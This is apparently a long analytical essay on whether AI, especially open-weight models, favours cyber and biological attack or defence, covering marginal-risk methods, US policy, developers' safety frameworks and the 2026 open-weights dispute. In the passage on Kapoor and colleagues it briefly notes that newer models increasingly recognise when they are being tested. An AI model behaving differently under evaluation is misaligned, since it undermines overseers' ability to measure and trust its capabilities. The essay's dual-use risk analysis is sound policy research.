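Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for the balance to shift towards defence. A defender who concentrates on one point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Below that level of investment, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and must do some damage if it succeeds at any point.

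Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship that fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). With one interceptor per missile, a 90 per cent chance of interception and missiles that never miss, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten, so more investment on both sides means more damage. The ship could avoid this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They are more hopeful about defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn.

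They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that if biological defence can ever cover every point, it will probably do so through protections that work against many pathogens at once. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, and an attacker can choose another, so covering every point would take a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might make. Cleaner air works against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has seen before, but does little about those that spread through food, water or touch.

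A single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence would therefore be of little use. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason: people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including the cost of attacking, the damage attacks do and the temptation to attack first. It recommends working to shift the balance towards defence, wherever it stands now.

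### What publication gives each side

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied with two arguments from computer security, that bad actors will build the technology anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, answered that these arguments come from a field where publication is unusually safe. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install the patch automatically.

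Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change locks by hand all over the world. The problem is worse in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps defenders only where a good defence exists and defenders can spread it easily.

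Shevlane and Dafoe also ask which attackers benefit from publication. Highly capable attackers could discover the knowledge themselves, and the least capable cannot use it even after it is published. Those in between gain the most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". What a researcher publishes determines who falls into it. Published code helps people who could not have written it, and published weights help people who could not have paid to train the model. For open weights, a major military is probably outside the zone, but a well-funded criminal group may be inside it. Many defenders are also inside it, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

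Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The argument still holds for fraud, but it is weaker for models that find software flaws, because defenders can use those models to write patches that are easy to distribute.

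*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) sorts the influences on the balance between offense and defense into six groups: a model's raw capability, who can use it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. Publishing a model's weights affects four of these: access, adaptation, spread and safeguards.

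Corsi and colleagues nevertheless think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. One person can make a deepfake, but protecting the public from them requires platforms, governments and users to cooperate. The paper classifies these influences without measuring them, so it cannot show how large the advantage is. It does identify a need for agreement among many defenders, which a better model cannot easily supply.

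### When both sides work faster

Counting flaws ignores how quickly they are discovered and dealt with. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue, which each flaw joins when someone discovers it and leaves when someone deals with it. In one example, AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast. Four times as many flaws pass through the queue in a given period, but each stays open for only a quarter as long, so the typical number of open flaws does not change. Equal acceleration is therefore neutral as measured by the number of open flaws, provided that it speeds up every part of the defence.

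Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, drop that condition. In their model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and then wait for people to install it. AI speeds up the technical steps but not the installation. Landolt and colleagues assume that installation takes about nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the patched software with the old version to learn where the flaw was.

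They solved this game for five successive models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, giving both sides each model at the same time. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's score, which counts damage as negative, improved only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the model before it, the score improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

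Landolt and colleagues attribute the result of equal access to the defender's longer list of steps. Their estimates suggest that another cause is that newer models improve attack more than defence. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and adding up the average waits gives the time to finish. When both sides use GPT-4o, the defender finishes slightly sooner despite the extra steps, needing about 35 weeks to release a patch while the attacker needs about 39 to prepare an exploit. When both use Mythos Preview, the defender needs about 10 weeks and the attacker about 7.

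Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate these weekly chances from the models' test results; nobody measured them. When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect the simulated experts' disagreements, a head start for the defender remained the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. But five roles played by one model probably disagree less than five people would, so the real uncertainty is larger. The general lesson depends less on the exact numbers. When AI speeds up every other step, waiting for people to install patches accounts for a growing share of the delay.

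The number of attackers may also grow during that wait. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who gather around an unpatched flaw and attract others. In this model, the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them.

A simplified calculation shows why. If the number of attackers grows at rate g while the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks at rate m, expected total attacker activity is proportional to 1/(m − g). Suppose m is 10 per cent a day. Raising g from 5 to 9 per cent multiplies the total by five, and at 10 per cent the total grows without limit. Discovery and patching happen one after the other, so the slower step determines how quickly flaws are closed, and a company that takes months to install patches stays exposed even if its model is very good at finding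 flaws.

Defenders can sometimes gain time by slowing everything down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that defenders can require a human to approve risky actions, limit the speed of data transfers or lock accounts after failed logins. Attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. The paper finds that a small change in the defender's relative speed can offset an exponentially large change in the number of attacks.

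For instance, suppose an attacker must get through ten layers of defence, each before the defender notices. If both are equally fast, the attacker has an even chance at each layer and gets through all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If the defender is twice as fast, the attacker's chance falls to one in three at each layer and about one in 59,000 overall. The defender could then face about 58 times as many attacks without suffering more break-ins.

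### Software that is safe before anyone installs it

Buterin expects software security to favour the defender eventually, but this depends on who has the best tools. He accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finding tool, they would find many bugs in the short term. But if such tools are openly available, he expects developers to run them on every new version of a program and remove the bugs before releasing it. In the 100-flaw illustration, it would then no longer matter how many people install the fix, because nobody would receive the flawed version.

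Buterin gives two further reasons for optimism. Developers increasingly isolate programs from each other, so a flaw in one need not endanger the rest, and the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code has been falling. His trend line for bugs comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and it assumes the best security techniques, so it is weak evidence about the code most organisations run. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

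By May 2026 Buterin was particularly emphasizing formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. Inabinet (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, reports that he expects AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. Once a proof has ruled out a flaw, an attacker with the same model gains nothing by searching for it. A verified program can still do harm if its specification leaves something out.

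Buterin expects two kinds of bugs to survive. Some will arise because people's intentions are too complicated to state exactly. Others will remain in parts of programs that do not affect security, where companies will probably use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over a system that keeps people alive.

His account of where software is heading is persuasive, but it mainly describes new software. Hospitals and factories still use machines that cannot run a verified replacement, and some receive no updates. While these machines remain in use, a published model can help developers write excellent new code and also help attackers break into old code. The long-run argument therefore does not show that any particular release will help defenders.

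### Human bodies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, fears that attack will far outpace defence in the long term. He expects many new weapons of mass destruction to appear as AI speeds up science. Even if the defence of infrastructure keeps up, he argues, human bodies are a very vulnerable target and, unlike software, are roughly fixed.

Ngo thinks people should start with a strong presumption in favour of open models. He also thinks it is easy to be disproportionately afraid of terrorists, and he worries more that a state such as North Korea could become able to kill billions of people. His argument about bodies applies to both terrorists and states.

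A more capable model may not be enough to protect the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of models that predict the behaviour of proteins, where even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. As models in a field approach the best possible performance, the leader also loses its advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack. A head start cannot solve this problem unless defenders use it to build something that works against the attack.

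Buterin told Wiblin that an attacker's advantage in one field need not lead to disaster, because stronger defence in others can make up for it. That works when an attacker must overcome defences in several fields, as when someone needs to break into a laboratory's computers to steal a dangerous design. It does not work once a disease is spreading, because secure software does not prevent infection.

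The better answer to Ngo is to change what reaches the body, and Buterin has estimated the effect. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected threefold, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which is his basis for claiming that such measures could stop existing airborne diseases, even measles.

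An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. In a population without immunity, each case of measles typically causes 12 to 18 others, according to *Guarding the gatekeepers*, a review of measles in healthcare settings. An 18-fold reduction would cut a typical figure of 15 new cases to about 0.83, so Buterin's arithmetic works there. If each case causes 18 others, the same reduction leaves exactly one new case per case, which isn't quite enough to shrink the outbreak.

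The usual range of 12 to 18 may also be too narrow. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* used 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries and obtained figures from 0.93 to 147, with fewer than 13 per cent of the central estimates in the usual range. *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* estimated about 30 for the 2025 outbreak with a simple model and about 75 with one that adds an incubation period. The simple model gave 20 if 92 per cent of local people were already immune and 83 if 98 per cent were, so the highest estimates may mostly reflect the assumptions. Still, if the number is 30, each case would cause about 1.7 new ones even with Buterin's measures, and the outbreak would grow.

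His calculation also assumes that the three measures work independently and that everyone adopts them. Without the weakest measure, the reduction is 12-fold, and new cases per infection fall from 15 only to 1.25. Incomplete adoption weakens the result much more. If the measures protect half of all contacts between people, and a protected contact spreads the disease at one-eighteenth of the normal rate, each case causes 15 × (0.5 + 0.5/18), or about 7.9, new cases. In this simple model, which assumes that people mix at random, the measures would have to cover almost 99 per cent of contacts to stop the outbreak.

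Less contagious diseases are easier to stop. If each case causes three new ones, covering about 71 per cent of contacts would be enough to stop the spread. Partial protection also slows any outbreak, which gives people time to develop a vaccine. Buterin agrees that some of his measures are unrealistic to deploy quickly today.

### Many attackers and a single failure

Publication can also increase the number of attackers. In the 100-flaw illustration, suppose ten attackers search independently and users install every fix. If each side can find only a tenth of the flaws, the ten attackers hold about 59 that the defender has missed, while a single attacker would hold 9. If each side can find nine-tenths, ten attackers hold 10 and a single attacker still holds 9. Extra attackers therefore add most to the number of usable flaws while the defender's tools still miss many of them. They remain a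 danger after the tools improve, because ten groups with the same flaw can attack more victims than one.

How much a remaining flaw matters depends on the harm it allows. For ordinary theft, the average number of remaining flaws is a reasonable measure of risk, and reducing it from 25 to 9 might prevent most of the losses. For an attack that could kill millions, the relevant measure is the chance that the attacker has no usable flaw at all. With one attacker and both sides finding 90 per cent of the 100 flaws, that chance is less than one in 10,000. Both sides would have to find about 99.3 per cent for it to reach one half.

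Biology has no fixed list of 100 flaws, and experiments on how much models help people make weapons are a better guide to the chance of an attack. Even so, the difference between average harm and the worst case still matters. A society can live with a tool that makes computer crime slightly more common if it also makes most systems safer, but many small gains in security do not make up for one release that causes a catastrophic pandemic.

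Ngo would like open models to stay a year or two behind the best closed ones. If they seem likely to catch up, he favours a compulsory period in which defenders can use a new model before its developer publishes the weights. The length would be fixed in advance so that officials and special interests cannot prolong it. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that defenders should have the model to themselves for about 24 weeks, although the figure depends on what they assume delay costs the company. The best length would differ greatly between fields, because software companies could find and fix many flaws in that time, but refitting buildings takes years.

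## Marginal risk: how the added danger of a release is measured and disputed

A developer about to publish a model has to judge that one release, whatever the long-run balance between attack and defence. The usual measure is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Suppose that without the release, criminals would attempt 100 attacks a year on a group of companies, 5 per cent would succeed, and each success would cost $10 million. The expected harm would be $50 million a year. Suppose the released model attracts more attackers and makes them more skilled, so they attempt 150 attacks a year and 8 per cent succeed. If the companies did nothing in response, the expected harm would rise to $120 million a year.

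The companies can download the model too, and their gain enters as a second step. Write H(A, D) for the expected harm when attackers have means A and defenders have means D, with 0 for what each side has now and 1 for what it has after the release. Then

marginal risk = [H(A₁, D₀) − H(A₀, D₀)] − [H(A₁, D₀) − H(A₁, D₁)].

The first bracket is the harm that better-equipped attackers add while defences stay as they are, $70 million in the example. The second is the harm that better defences then remove. If they bring the success rate down to 4 per cent, the companies lose $60 million a year, and the marginal risk is $10 million. If they bring it down to 3 per cent, the companies lose $45 million, and the marginal risk is minus $5 million, so the release has made them safer. Anyone who supports open weights on d/acc grounds expects the marginal risk to be negative.

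Attackers usually benefit sooner than defenders. If the companies take six months to install the better defences, they lose an extra $35 million in that time. The defences then save them $5 million a year, so they need seven years to recover the loss.

The formula for the added risk of a catastrophe is simple, but the numbers in it are very hard to estimate. A release that raises the chance of a pandemic killing ten million people by a tenth of a percentage point adds 10,000 expected deaths, and no experiment with a few hundred volunteers could detect so small a change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes building the estimate from parts. Analysts describe an attack scenario, estimate each number in it for a world where nobody uses language models, and then repeat the estimates with the models included. They base the first set of estimates on historical frequencies,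 incident reports and experts in the field.

### The six steps

Most of the current vocabulary comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The 25 researchers, some of them at organisations that publish or host open models, thought people were failing to address each other's arguments because each study of misuse answered a different part of the question. They borrowed a procedure from computer security and asked that every study follow all of its steps.

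1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker has other methods and resources than a state.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already protects people, such as spam filters, laws, or the bounties companies pay to those who report software flaws.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Show what the open model adds, given that risk and those defences. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds nothing.
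5. **Ease of new defences.** Ask how defenders will adapt, including by using the model themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

In the formula, existing risk and existing defences determine the harm without the release, the evidence of added risk is used to estimate the attackers' gain, and the ease of new defences determines how much of that gain defenders offset. Leaving out either the existing risk or the defenders' response makes a release look more dangerous than it is.

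Kapoor and colleagues then examined seven studies, one each on targeted phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the analyses were incomplete. The researchers added that these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong.

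They also worked through two cases themselves, with different results. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had such tools, defenders could run the same tools first, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding at it with open models. A closed model would not obviously have been safer, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether an attacker or the program's owner makes it. For sexual images made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had already misused Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person and then run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

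The judgement about software flaws describes February 2024 and should not be quoted as current. Kapoor and colleagues said it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since become very good at hacking, and real attacks in 2026 tested those assumptions. Their complaint about missing comparisons still applied in November 2026, when Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have. Testing has also become harder because the newest models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

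A complete analysis of marginal risk would still not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or count what people lose if the developer withholds the model. It also covers only risks that someone has already identified.

### How the US government used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on models with widely available weights, and the task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The agency received 332 public comments. Many of them, from companies, universities and campaigners, asked it to judge open models by marginal risk.

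NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) defined marginal risk more strictly than most. To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater with public weights than with closed ones. It also had to exceed the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. Finally, it had to come from future models and go beyond what already published models could do, since nobody can take those back. NTIA applied the same three conditions to benefits.

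NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds of concern, and be ready to restrict access if a threshold was crossed. It also warned that the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

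The agency's remedy was to watch closed models, whose abilities were likely to appear in open ones "within months or years". How well this works depends on the capability lag between closed and open models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the report, quotes one organisation that put the lag at about a year and a half and a company that put it at six months to a year. Scott Alexander now puts it at about six months. On his estimate, an agency would have roughly half a year to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, evaluate it and pass a restriction.

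President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. By then, AI companies had begun using marginal risk in their own decisions, which raised a problem that NTIA had only partly recognized.

### Ten small steps

Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each adds 10 per cent to the risk that exists at the time. Each can truthfully say that its release changed little, but together they have multiplied the risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. A single model that raised the risk that much would probably have caused alarm, but ten smaller increases might not. A developer could even make each of its own releases look safer by releasing models more often, with smaller improvements each time.

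The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small marginal risks accumulate until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing. The problem arises from the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each release raises the level of risk against which the next is compared. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the lack of a shared baseline as an unsolved problem.

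Percentages also don't show the absolute size of an increase in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks, and recommends stating increases in absolute terms. In the ten-release example, if the original risk is 100 deaths a year, the first release adds 10 and the tenth adds about 24, though both developers report 10 per cent.

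One reply is to fix the baseline. If everyone measures against 2023, the tenth developer has to report 2.6 times the original risk and cannot call the change small. Another is to limit the total increase. If the limit were 50 per cent above the original risk, the first four releases would pass, with a combined increase of 46 per cent, but the fifth would fail because it would bring the increase to 61 per cent. Other industries have absolute limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of failures that would bring down an aircraft may not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight, and the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable.

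Both replies have problems. Someone has to track the combined increase in risk and decide who may use up the allowance, and the developer of the fifth model will object that the first four caused most of the increase. The risk is also much harder to measure than a jet engine's failure rate, because there have been no AI-assisted catastrophes to count. Companies therefore mostly set limits on a model's capabilities, as a proxy for the harm it would cause.

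A moving baseline correctly measures what a developer would achieve by withholding a model. If nine equivalent models are already on the internet, withholding a tenth protects almost nobody. European transport regulation also uses a moving baseline, requiring a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. That rule permits no increase in risk, so risk does not build up as it does in AI, where a small increase is tolerated each time. It therefore makes sense to use the moving baseline to predict the effect of one release, and the fixed one to decide how much total danger to accept and how much to spend on defences.

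The moving baseline is much harder to defend when developers include models that don't exist yet. Two companies may each plan to publish a dangerous model and expect the other to do the same. Each can then calculate a marginal risk near zero and go ahead, although an agreement between them would have prevented the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

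### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have written comparisons with rivals into their safety frameworks, which promise certain precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of thirteen organisations and found such comparisons in at least six. The table shows the position in October 2025.

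| Developer | Version | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent ones; would then press for US regulation |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacks comparable ones and overall risk would not rise meaningfully; would announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
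| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security levels if its model can do little more than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a threshold as reached only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers uplift beyond other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include rivals' models |

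Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said explicitly that they might relax a precaution. The other three used the comparison to judge whether a model is dangerous at all, which can have the same effect. Companies often revise these documents. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of such changes, records one framework in which "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" for models at the high risk level.

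Williams and colleagues see why a company would want such a clause, since strict safeguards cost money and may protect nobody if a similar model has none. But they doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company struggles to tell what its own model can do, knows less about a rival's, and may miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret. A second unsafe model also usually adds risk, because more people will use it and because an attacker can combine two models with different strengths. They think a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

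Open weights make these clauses matter more. An open-weight model whose safeguards users can strip away is permanently a rival with weak safeguards, so publishing it could lead several closed developers to relax their own precautions at about the same time. That indirect harm belongs in the marginal risk of the release, although none of the six steps covers it. Relaxing security against theft is quite reasonable, since there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download equivalent ones, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow it. Relaxing safeguards against misuse is harder to justify, because people who would never set up a model themselves can use a closed one through a website.

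### The letters of July 2026

The dispute became public in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Critics noted that both companies sell closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones.

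Two days later, a group of companies led by Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed a little later. The signatories also had money at stake, since many of them sell the chips, cloud services and applications that free models make more valuable. Because both sides have commercial motives, their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

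The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a model once it is released and modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition mainly on defensive grounds, arguing that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that many teams with access to a model can find more flaws than a few can, and that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

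The letter addresses only the defenders' half of the marginal-risk formula. Defenders could gain from a model while attackers gain more, and the letter gives no estimate of either gain. Its examples come from computer security, where its case is strongest, and it does not mention biology. The signatories also conclude that everyone should have strong models because defenders need them, although a developer could give the models to defenders alone. Their complaint about dependence on a few providers is a better argument against restricting access that way, and it is essentially Buterin's.

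Anthropic replied on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*, written by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had come under suspicion partly because Anthropic was the most prominent holdout from the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help against misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses the rule would cover.

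Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. He disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He would settle such questions by testing every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, in every country including China.

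Tests of this kind would supply much of what Kapoor and colleagues found missing. But they mainly measure what a model can do for an attacker, and much less how fast hospitals will install patches or how soon a vaccine will be ready. Whether the marginal risk is positive or negative may depend on those defenses. Amodei also leaves open what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If the developer may not publish it, compulsory testing amounts to a ban on the strongest open models, even though open models as a category remain legal. In August, Scott Alexander observed on Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic's statement left readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

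### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is neutral about open weights. He thinks they probably cannot last, but he would let that become clear on its own, because governments hate preparing for disasters and love reacting to them, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the Covid pandemic. In his view, people who demand action in advance use up a great deal of goodwill and usually lose. He argues that they should demand it only where waiting for the first signs of disaster would be too late.

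By that test, a hostile superintelligence justifies acting early, because it would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Crime with open-weight models does not, because Alexander expects that if criminals use them to steal billions of dollars, the public will panic and the government will ban the models long before the internet collapses. He expects the same of biological terrorism, because most biological terrorists are very bad at it. The median attack by a non-state group in Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an anthrax letter that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make the government act.

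The best objection, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answers that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that the hacking alone will get people's attention.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the numbers. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every three months, the interval lasts two and a quarter years, and if it doubles every year, nine years. Suppose attacks that would serve as a warning occur at random at a steady average rate. The chance that none occurs in the interval is e^(−rate × years):

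| Warning attacks, on average | Interval of 2¼ years | Interval of 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 64% | 17% |
| One every two years | 32% | 1% |
| One a year | 11% | under 0.1% |

Alexander is probably right if progress is slow. If progress is fast and attacks are rare, there is a better than even chance that the warning never comes. His point about frequency helps his case. If AI tripled the rate from one to three attacks every five years, the chance of no warning over two and a quarter years would fall from 64 to 26 per cent, though that is still a large risk to take with a pandemic.

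The rate of attacks that prompt action against open models is also lower than the rate of attempts. An attack that kills nobody may attract little notice, and it prompts action only if investigators learn that the attacker used an open model. Running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may have to find the evidence on the attacker's computer.

A warning attack would also take time to have an effect. If a government took a year to respond, the interval of two and a quarter years would shrink to one and a quarter. With an average of one warning attack a year, the chance of getting none in time would rise from 11 to 29 per cent. Even a prompt ban would not recall the models already published, which might by then be much more dangerous than the one used in the small attack. And since the best open-weight models are Chinese, alarm in the United States would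 have to lead to a rule that binds China.

The low median is not very reassuring either, because the biological terrorists most likely to cause a catastrophe are unusually able, and a less able group will not necessarily strike first.

Alexander's remark about hacking is the better defence of his policy of waiting. The same general-purpose model helps with computer crime and biology, and computer crime happens every day, so a scandal over hacking could well lead to restrictions that also cover biology. This fails if open models help defenders cope with the hacking, as supporters of open weights hope, because there would then be no scandal to prompt the restrictions. It also fails if a developer publishes a model with dangerous biological knowledge before the scandal happens. Waiting is therefore reasonable for hacking, where the losses are mostly recoverable, but much harder to defend for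 pandemics.

### The case for a fixed line

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI), argues against waiting. It compares the spread of AI to terrorists with the spread of nuclear material, which rival powers have restricted together because none of them benefits when terrorists get a bomb.

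Hendrycks and colleagues propose a two-part rule for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Technologies that favour defence should be spread widely. For those that favour attack, the rule depends on how severe the harm could be. If it would stay local, the case for unrestricted release is debatable, and if it could become catastrophic, the technology's spread should be limited. The first part is almost exactly d/acc. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the signatories of the industry letter about the facts, since they think AI often favours attack. They argue that cures for an engineered virus would lag behind the virus, and that power stations and waterworks run software that may go unpatched for years or decades, because the machines cannot stop or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser,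 is in a better position.

Their most specific proposal is an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model equivalent to an expert virologist. They suggest that such a release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to use a biological weapon. They would therefore secure closed models against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against the best foreign spies, which they think would take years and drive away the foreign scientists the companies need. They would also track advanced AI chips the way governments track enriched uranium.

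Uranium is a better comparison for chips than for models. Chip tracking and Buterin's proposed pause could both slow the training of new models, but would do little about a published model that runs on modest hardware. The rule of sorting whole models into those to spread and those to limit is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because one model may favour defence in well-maintained software and attack in biology. Spreading such a model would mean accepting the biological risk, while limiting it would mean giving up the defensive benefit.

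A fixed line avoids the problem of ten small steps because it doesn't move as others publish more models, but models may pass it before governments agree on it. In early 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some leading systems without biological safeguards already scored above experts on numerous virology tests. Open-weight models lag the leading systems by several months, so they have probably reached those scores since. If the line means test scores, a ban now would come too late to keep the ability secret, and the next model at the same level would add little danger. If it means practical help to someone trying to make a virus in a laboratory, test scores cannot show whether any model has crossed it, and the evidence has to come from experiments with human participants.

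## Biological weapons: trials and expert forecasts

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models that developers have since replaced several times. In a 2023 classroom exercise, chatbots gave students relevant information about dangerous biology, but the exercise had no comparison group. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time). The same year, Anthropic divided 30 experts into three groups and found that Claude 3 gave no significant help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists all three studies in a table of human trials (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).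 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) described the field as young and often speculative.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

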